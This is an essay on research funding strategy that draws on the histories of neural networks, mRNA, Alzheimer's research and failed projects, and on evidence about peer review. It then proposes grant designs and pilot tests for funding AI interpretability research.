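In the 1970s a few scattered researchers, a larger share of them in Europe than before, kept working on neural networks. Many moved towards psychology and neuroscience, where a model of the brain could be interesting even if it was not useful for AI. According to the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research with unexpected benefits, a group in San Diego revived the subject. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had grants from the National Science Foundation. The Sloan Foundation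 paid for a programme that brought in young scientists from several fields, including Geoffrey Hinton. The Navy office and a private foundation supported the group's later work.

Some private funders deliberately looked for unfashionable research. A man from the System Development Corporation told one neural network researcher that the corporation wanted research that "won't work or, if it does work, won't work for a long time", as quoted in Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015).

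In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. The method dealt with many of the problems that Minsky and Papert had raised. The San Diego group also told DARPA that the field had been underfunded for at least a decade, and DARPA soon began to support it again. But backpropagation produced disappointing results because computers were slow and datasets were small.

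In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski calculated that simulating the brain in real time would take about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. He estimated that if the price of computing kept falling tenfold every five years, a machine that fast would cost $3 million by about 2015. This gave funders reason to think that a fair test of large neural networks might be decades away. It was not a forecast of when such networks would work, because they could be useful without matching the brain.

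The Canadian research institute CIFAR supported Hinton as a fellow from 1987 to 1998. In 2004 it agreed to fund a neural network programme led by Hinton, at a cost of about $10 million over ten years. If the programme had 15 members, the number of people at the meeting where it was pitched, that comes to about $67,000 per member per year. A summer school that began in 2005 with 28 participants has since trained more than 2,700 people (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

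Mel Silverman, a physician, advised CIFAR on which programmes to approve. Most computer scientists at the time thought the group's idea was foolish, but Silverman liked their ambition and noticed how closely the others listened to Hinton. Silverman and Lighthill both came from outside the field, so outside judges can either save an unpopular approach or hurt it.

Most computer scientists changed their minds about neural networks after Hinton and two students used backpropagation in 2012 to train a large network to classify images. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 25% for other systems. The network ran on chips that Nvidia had developed mainly for video games and learned from a large collection of labelled images that other researchers had assembled, neither of which CIFAR had funded.

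CIFAR also didn't have to pay Hinton's salary. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists university posts almost without a break from 1982. CIFAR probably deserves credit for bringing the group together and attracting students, but it is hard to say whether neural networks would have taken much longer to succeed without it.

### Katalin Karikó and messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions that cells use to make a protein, so delivering it safely could let a patient's own cells make a drug or the target for a vaccine. In 1990 researchers in Wisconsin injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it encoded. But mRNA breaks down quickly and can cause severe inflammation, so most funders considered it a poor basis for medicines.

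Katalin Karikó started working on mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania in 1989 and repeatedly applied for grants without success. The university demoted her in 1995. She could continue because colleagues in cardiology and neurosurgery found her a salary and laboratory space. In 1997 she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine and had government grants. Her research therefore received public money, but mostly through people whose own work was easier to fund.

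In 2005 Karikó and Weissman reported that replacing one of the building blocks of mRNA with a slightly different one prevented much of the immune reaction. *Nature* had rejected the paper as an incremental advance, and few people paid attention when another journal published it. But a few investors were becoming interested in mRNA. Two German brothers, Andreas and Thomas Strüngmann, put €150 million into BioNTech when it was founded in 2008. In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million, and Karikó joined BioNTech.

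The 2020 trials changed most people's minds about mRNA vaccines. The two main trials enrolled more than 70,000 volunteers, and both vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic COVID-19 cases. Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize three years later.

The grant reviewers of the 1990s were right that mRNA was not ready to use as a drug. Even after Karikó and Weissman's discovery, the vaccines depended on tiny fat particles that other researchers had developed to carry RNA into cells. But the reviewers were wrong to treat an unsolved problem as a reason to fund almost nothing. A few salaries would have kept the work going, but no funder had taken responsibility for paying them, and Karikó might have had to stop if her colleagues had been less generous.

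### The argument over Alzheimer's disease

The outcomes for neural networks and mRNA are clear, but researchers still disagree about whether the main theory of Alzheimer's disease deserved its dominance. The brains of people with the disease contain clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in an influential 1992 paper, the build-up of amyloid starts the disease and other damage follows.

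The amyloid theory of Alzheimer's had strong evidence from the beginning. Some families have rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid, and members who inherit them develop the disease unusually young. In 2012 researchers in Iceland found a mutation that reduces amyloid production and protects people from Alzheimer's.

Critics say that supporters of the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's used their influence to hold back rival theories. In 2019 the medical news site STAT published interviews with scientists who said that they had grants and papers rejected, and that their careers suffered, because they questioned amyloid. One rival theory is that herpes viruses contribute to the disease. Ruth Itzhaki's group in Manchester reported viral DNA in the brains of elderly people in 1991, but the main American trial of an antiviral drug did not enrol its first patients until 2018.

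Meanwhile, companies tested one amyloid drug after another, and nearly all failed. Some drugs that block amyloid production made patients' thinking worse. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a much-cited 2006 paper about one form of amyloid because its images had been manipulated. That paper damaged the field's reputation, but the genetic evidence does not depend on it.

Two antibodies that remove amyloid have since slowed the disease, while several drugs with other targets have failed.

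| Drug | Target | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | Amyloid | 1,795 | 27% slower decline (2022) |
| Gantenerumab | Amyloid | 1,965 | No significant slowing (2022) |
| Donanemab | Amyloid | 1,736 | 29% slower decline (2023) |
| Atuzaginstat | A bacterium found in gum disease | 643 | No overall benefit (2021) |
| Valacyclovir | Herpes viruses | 120 | No benefit (2025) |
| Semaglutide | Metabolism and inflammation | 3,808 | No slowing (2025) |

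The benefits of the successful antibodies are modest. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. At the placebo group's pace, a decline equal to that 0.45-point difference takes about five months. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% on donanemab. The swelling usually caused no symptoms, but a few patients died.

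Critics consider this a poor return on three decades of work. They can also argue that the failures of rival drugs don't disprove the theories behind them. Amyloid drugs failed for years before lecanemab succeeded, and gantenerumab failed even though it has the same target. With more basic research, supporters of other theories might have chosen better drugs or known which patients to treat. The valacyclovir trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

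Defenders of the amyloid approach reply that it still has the best results in large trials. If funders had abandoned it after the failures of the early 2010s, patients would not have these antibodies. Neglect also doesn't easily explain semaglutide's failure, because its manufacturer tested it in more people than either of the successful antibody trials enrolled.

Both sides could be partly right. The evidence justified giving amyloid a large share of the money, but not necessarily as large a share as it got, and nobody can know what a more even split in the 1990s would have produced. The defenders may also be right that doctors have been treating patients too late. A trial of lecanemab in people without symptoms is due to finish near the end of the decade, and a strong result would support that view.

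The conflict became less severe because the US government increased its annual spending on Alzheimer's research from about $500 million in the early 2010s to more than $3 billion a decade later. It could then support more of the rival theories without taking money away from amyloid research.

### Money that did not pay off

Patient funding has also supported unpopular ideas that never worked. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result, and most physicists soon dismissed it. A laboratory in France backed by Toyota supported work on cold fusion until 1998, reportedly spending £12 million. Google spent about $10 million on a new investigation between 2015 and 2019, in which about 30 researchers found no evidence of cold fusion.

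A funder who took expert rejection as a sign of hidden promise would have supported cold fusion as readily as neural networks. But neural networks and mRNA research both had early results that other people could check. The perceptron could learn a simple task, and mouse muscles made protein from injected mRNA. These results were small and far from a useful product, but supporters of cold fusion never had one as dependable.

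Large budgets don't guarantee success. In 1981 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year computing research programme with a planned budget of $850 million. It aimed to build powerful parallel computers for symbolic AI, which neural network researchers regarded as the rival approach. The American and British governments responded with large programmes of their own.

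The Japanese researchers built parallel machines that ran logic programs, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers were improving quickly. The history website Brewminate credits the project with advances in parallel programming but says it fell short of its promise of human-like reasoning. The government had spent about $400 million by 1992. That was less than half the amount originally planned, but about 40 times what CIFAR spent on neural networks in the first decade of its programme.

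One American response to the Japanese project lasted much longer. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, which tried to give computers common sense by having people write down millions of everyday facts and rules. By one estimate it cost $200 million over four decades. Cyc found some commercial and government uses, but it never became the general reasoning system that Lenat had hoped for. It had a committed leader and decades of support, so a lack of patience does not explain why it fell short. Language models have since learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text.

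### Counting the failures

Stories about vindicated outsiders suffer from survivorship bias, which means that people study the successes and overlook the failures. Suppose someone writes a book about ten neglected ideas that turned out to be right. The book would be equally impressive in each of these cases:

| Neglected ideas that received funding | Ideas that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
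| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |

In the first case a funder should back neglected ideas enthusiastically, but in the last it should back only those that are very cheap or very valuable. The book doesn't mention the failures, so readers can't use it to tell which case is true.

A large number of successes from neglected ideas doesn't prove that such ideas are good bets. Suppose funders support 1,000 neglected ideas, each with a 1% chance of success, and 100 popular ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, 10 neglected ideas and 20 popular ones succeed. A third of the successes come from neglected ideas, although each popular idea is 20 times as likely to work.

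But the book also leaves out some good ideas. If Karikó had left research in 1995 and nobody else had solved the problem of inflammation, people might now remember mRNA as something scientists tried without success in the 1990s. Nobody knows how many good ideas ended that way. Collections of success stories therefore leave out unfunded good ideas as well as funded bad ones.

A funder can get a better estimate by looking at everything one organisation supported. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* describes the neural network programme as one of 14 at CIFAR. Suppose, pessimistically, that each cost $10 million over a decade and the other 13 achieved nothing. CIFAR would then have spent $140 million, about a sixth of the Fifth Generation project's planned budget, to get one great success. This example is still biased. People talk about CIFAR's programmes largely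 because of Hinton's, and equally patient funders with no famous success attract much less attention.

### The price of keeping an option open

Keeping an unpopular approach going can cost much less than developing it. A $10 million programme with a 1% chance of producing something worth $1 billion breaks even on average. CIFAR's programme was small enough to be worthwhile at such odds. To break even, an $850 million project would need an 85% chance of producing the same benefit.

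The stability of the funding mattered as well as its cost. CIFAR funds its programmes for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* dates the first renewal of the neural network programme to 2008, four years before the image recognition result that persuaded most other researchers. CIFAR would have closed the programme if it had required neural networks to beat the leading image recognition methods by 2008.

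An interpretability funder would probably have to pay more. CIFAR could support a researcher for about $67,000 a year because universities covered most salaries, but many interpretability researchers depend on grants for their whole income. At the $200,000 per person assumed earlier, a group of 15 would cost $3 million a year, or $30 million over a decade. The yearly cost would still be less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025, and the group would be about as large as the one working on causal abstraction.

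Small grants might not pay for the final test of an approach. Neural networks needed fast chips and a large dataset, and mRNA vaccines needed very large clinical trials. But by the time these were available, researchers knew how to use them. A funder who keeps a small group together can leave the expensive test until it becomes affordable or another funder will pay for it.

However, neglected approaches can take decades to succeed. Neural networks took 43 years to go from *Perceptrons* to the 2012 result, and mRNA took 30 years to go from the mouse experiment to an authorised vaccine. Interpretability funders may not have that long if AI continues to improve at its current pace. Small, stable grants make the most sense for approaches whose main obstacle could disappear within a few years, for example because computing becomes cheaper or AI agents take over some of the work.

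## How well early promise can be judged, and how to design grants around the limits

Grant reviewers repeatedly turned down Katalin Karikó in the 1990s. Mel Silverman, a physician, saw promise in Geoffrey Hinton's group when most computer scientists did not. But we can't tell from two famous cases how often reviewers are right. The best evidence comes from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has scored applications for decades and researchers can count the resulting papers.

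### What review scores predict

In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published an analysis of 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Reviewers had given each one a percentile score, where 0 was the best. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's earlier papers, grants and university. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Reviewers had apparently noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

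A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH could have afforded only half of these grants, choosing by score would have funded 58% of the more cited half, compared with 50% if it had drawn lots. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

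The two results are much closer than they seem. The average grant in the full data earned 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 43, while the standard deviation was 574, about 13 times as large. A straight-line relationship of that strength would account for less than 1% of the variation, even with the weaker grants included. Better scores go with better results on average, but they are very little help in predicting how any single grant will do.

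Fang and colleagues also removed the comparisons that reviewers probably find easiest. Among the remaining grants, only those with the very best scores, 0 to 2, earned significantly more citations than the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that famous applicants may simply attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's adjustments for past success make fame unlikely to be the whole explanation.

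A small average advantage helps an agency that makes thousands of grants a year, but a philanthropist who makes ten would hardly notice it. Li and Agha's main comparisons were also between proposals in the same field, so they don't show that reviewers can choose between rival approaches. Citations would be a poor guide to that choice, because a paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could have collected plenty in 2024 whether or not the method turned out to be useful.

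### Why reviewers struggle with the best proposals

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about which applications were better. Slides on a related experiment, Carnes and Pier (2017), *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Discussion had led different panels to different conclusions, so a funder should not be reassured when a panel is unanimous.

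Pier and colleagues used only applications that eventually won funding, which makes agreement harder because the applications vary less in quality. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found that the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 across all 72 applications to a biomedical programme, but close to zero among the best applications alone. A narrow range of quality can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Agreement was still low when 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed to win funding.

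Reviewers seem better at recognising weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers gave the same funding recommendation for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

Choosing different reviewers may not help much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.75. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from the stable habits of particular reviewers. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. A funder can reasonably ask reviewers to remove the weak proposals, but shouldn't pay much for a precise ranking of the rest.

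### The penalty for novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas. At an American medical school, 142 researchers each scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without seeing the applicants' names. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjustments for topic, format and the applicant's record, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a 10-point scale. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth.

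The penalty for novelty is weaker evidence of bias than its size suggests. The estimate uses 689 of the 2,130 reviews, and without the adjustments the penalty shrinks to about a quarter of a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

Their other main finding is more secure because it rests on random assignment. Reviewers scored proposals closest to their own expertise about a point lower than those furthest from it, probably because experts notice more faults. This goes against the common fear that specialists favour their own kind of work. If three dictionary specialists review a dictionary proposal and three generalists review a geometric one, the geometric proposal could score a point higher for that reason alone. A funder should give every proposal the same mix of specialists and outsiders.

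### Forecasts by language models

Language models may be better than people at some parts of judging early promise. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick which of two ideas from published AI papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 at first did no better than chance. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, luck could account for much of the difference. The system's accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%.

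Small models can learn the task too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 20% to 77%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the untrained model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and the improvement overstates how much the model learned about research.

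Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 real experiments in nine settings, such as training a small language model or making one run faster, and had Claude Opus 5 predict how much each proposed change would help. In five of these settings, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.51 when the model had no past results and 0.77 when it had records from the same setting. When the model had to choose three of 16 candidate changes, the records cut the loss from missing the best one by 58%.

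The records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one setting, and the worst model with records scored higher (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Records from other settings also helped, but less.

These forecasts concern changes that can be scored numerically. A model might therefore help a team choose between recipes for training a probe, but there is no evidence that it could help a funder judge whether research on geometry will prove more useful than research on circuits. Even a very accurate prediction of which SAE will have the lowest reconstruction error would be of little use.

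Even so, an archive of past attempts would be worth having. Computing for the experiments that Wang and colleagues used would cost about $516,000 at $3 an hour. A funder could build a similar archive for interpretability by requiring every team to record what it tried, including what failed.

### Which early results are informative?

An early result is informative if it would change someone's mind about the approach. For example, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind learned far more from comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary probes than from better reconstruction scores.

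A funder can check for this with some arithmetic. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of being useful. The percentages here are invented to show how a result should change that estimate.

| Test | Passes if useful | Passes if not useful | Chance it is useful after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reconstruction error | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Different results on a randomised model | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
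| Beats a strong simple baseline on unfamiliar data | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| A standard no current method can meet | 0% | 0% | – | 20% |

Lower reconstruction error barely changes the estimate of an approach's promise, because almost any competent team can achieve it. A control test on a randomised model mainly helps funders decide what to stop funding, because useful methods seldom fail it. Beating a strong baseline is a stronger reason to spend more than losing to one is to stop. In June 2026, for example, probes lost to a monitor that reads text, but they had improved greatly by October.

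Both informative tests are cheap. Running a probe on a randomised model takes minutes once the code exists. Testing a dictionary this way requires a second training run, which adds about $12,000 for a dictionary the size of the Gemma 2 transcoder. In 2025, Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants check flexible probes against random labels and a randomised model, but did not require it. Requiring these checks would cost a funder almost nothing.

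The last row represents Gao's strictest tests of understanding, which can't separate good techniques from bad ones because every technique scores zero. Funders of circuit research need a test that the best current work passes and most work fails. Gao's group at OpenAI has already made one of the weaker tests harder to pass by freezing everything outside the circuit at its average over all kinds of training text. Earlier researchers had used averages over prompts for the task being studied, which made the test easier to pass because those averages can still carry information about the task.

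### Was the high bar for transparent architectures a mistake?

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy marked transparent architectures with a dagger to show that proposals on the topic faced a high bar. It doubted its own expertise, wrote that the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and advised applicants with another option to choose that instead. Later that year Gao and colleagues published their work on weight-sparse transformers, which are one such architecture.

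Open Philanthropy may have misjudged this topic. It expected progress to be hard, but within months work on it produced one of the year's most interesting papers. The warning may also have discouraged outside researchers from entering the area, leaving it to a company.

The computing was also affordable. Open Philanthropy wanted each project eventually to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small model released in 2023. Training a model of that size on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 88 hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, and costs about $260. A weight-sparse model of equal ability needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, so one run would cost between $26,000 and $260,000. A team would need many runs, but grants under the call could reach $5 million.

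Funders can also partly make up for a lack of expertise by paying outside reviewers. Suppose one proposal in ten is good. A funder who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will pick a good one 10% of the time. If reviewers approve 80% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones, 31% of the approved proposals will be good.

Open Philanthropy's high bar didn't rule out funding this work, and setting it could still have been reasonable even though a success followed. Open Philanthropy knew of earlier attempts to design readable models, and one strong paper doesn't show how many other attempts failed. OpenAI also did the work without philanthropic money, so a grant for the same project would have added little. It's also still unclear whether the approach is tractable, since nobody yet knows whether large weight-sparse models would stay readable.

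The daggers seem to reflect the reviewers' limits as much as the merits of the research. In all three areas with daggers, Open Philanthropy said it might lack the expertise to judge proposals. It also used the same sentence about intellectual appeal for conceptual work on AI risk, a very different subject.

The high bar was defensible for multimillion-dollar grants, but Open Philanthropy made a mistake by not setting a lower one for small grants. In the same document, it said it expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, another area marked with a dagger. These grants could occasionally pay for a small pilot. Open Philanthropy did not offer them for transparent architectures. A few such grants would have let researchers produce evidence that it could judge more easily than a proposal.

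### Comparing grant designs

**Staged grants** pay for a short first phase and continue only if the work passes a test agreed in advance. Their value depends on how good the test is. In the earlier example with $20 million and four approaches, a funder could pay for one project on each, or run four pilots first and then fund three projects. In the table, the three projects are spread as evenly as possible among the approaches that passed, or go to any three approaches if none passed.

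| Workable approaches that pass | Unworkable approaches that pass | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No pilots | No pilots | 59% |
| 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 100% | 0% | 74% |

A mediocre pilot is barely worth its cost, because the funder gives up a full project to pay for it. Funding in stages therefore suits approaches with quick tests that separate promising work from unpromising work, and the first stage should be as cheap as possible. The funder has to set the stopping rule before work begins, because a team that has spent six months on an idea can nearly always find a reason to continue. To use Weitzman's search rule, the funder also needs an honest result from each project before deciding which one to try next.

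**Long grants to people** let researchers change their plans. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports scientists for years and tolerates early failure. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones who had NIH grants. The institute's scientists moved into newer topics and produced more highly cited papers, but also more that flopped. This is the best evidence for this kind of funding, though it isn't a randomised trial. The institute picks exceptional people and gives them money and prestige as well as time, so nobody can be sure which of these made the difference. It is also weak evidence about unproven researchers, who do much of the work in a young field such as interpretability.

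**Partial lotteries** are a way to choose among good proposals that reviewers can't rank. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best fifth of proposals and that the NIH then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council used a lottery for one programme in 2015. *Research Funding* argues for the idea at greater length but doesn't test it.

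The NIH data suggest that a lottery would lose little, since choosing by score found 58% of the more productive half, compared with 50% by chance. A lottery would also remove any penalty for novelty among the finalists, though not when reviewers choose the finalists. Because the draw would be random, the funder could compare winners with losers to learn what the grants achieved. A small funder should hold a separate draw for each approach. If a single draw picks four of ten finalists and only one of the ten works on causal abstraction, that approach has a 60% chance of getting nothing.

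**Prizes and contests** don't require anyone to judge promise, because they are awarded for results. But Schmidt Sciences' lie-detection contest showed that they work only alongside grants that support the teams while they compete.

**A reserved share** sets aside part of a budget for approaches that would lose an ordinary competition. Li and Agha found some indirect support for this. About 1% of the grants in their data had scores worse than 50, which would normally have meant rejection. NIH staff funded them anyway, and these grants did better than their scores predicted. This suggests informed staff can sometimes spot good work that a panel has missed. The staff made very few exceptions, so the result doesn't support funding low-scoring proposals in general. An approach should qualify for the reserved money if few people work on it and no other funder has committed to it. Its proposals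 should still pass the same early checks as all others.

| Approach | Design that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | Staged grants | Cheap controls exist, and other funders will pay for routine improvements |
| Nonlinear or geometric | Staged grants, with a lottery among those that pass | One steering experiment can rule out a supposed curve |
| Circuit and causal | Long grants to people, with a reserved share for causal abstraction | Useful results may take years, and few people work on the theory |
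| No mechanism needed | Contests, with research grants for the entrants | Organisers can score a detector against known answers |

### Questions for a first stage

Six months of one researcher's time costs about $100,000 at the salary assumed earlier. That should be enough to answer most of the following questions for a study of an existing open model. A team that has to train its own models may need more time and computing power.

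1. What result would convince the team that its idea is wrong? The team should write this down before the money arrives.
2. Does the method give clearly different results on a randomised copy of the model?
3. How does it compare with the strongest simple baseline, after equal effort on both? Every team should report this, but only a team that promises a detector should have to win.
4. Does the finding survive a second training run, another model and, where relevant, another layer?
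5. When the researchers alter the part of the model they have identified, does its behaviour change as they predicted, on examples they had not used before?
6. How do the cost and the unexplained remainder grow across three sizes of model?
7. What did the team try that failed?

The funder should set separate pass marks for each approach. A geometric team might have to show that points between its examples correspond to meaningful states of the model. A circuit team might have to predict one error that nobody has yet observed. Someone outside the team, preferably from a rival approach, should run the second and third checks, because researchers tend to put less effort into a baseline they hope to beat.

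The funder should publish the answers from every team, including those whose grants it ends, so that other researchers can avoid repeating the failures. After a few rounds, the funder could also test whether a language model that has read the earlier answers can predict which new projects will pass.
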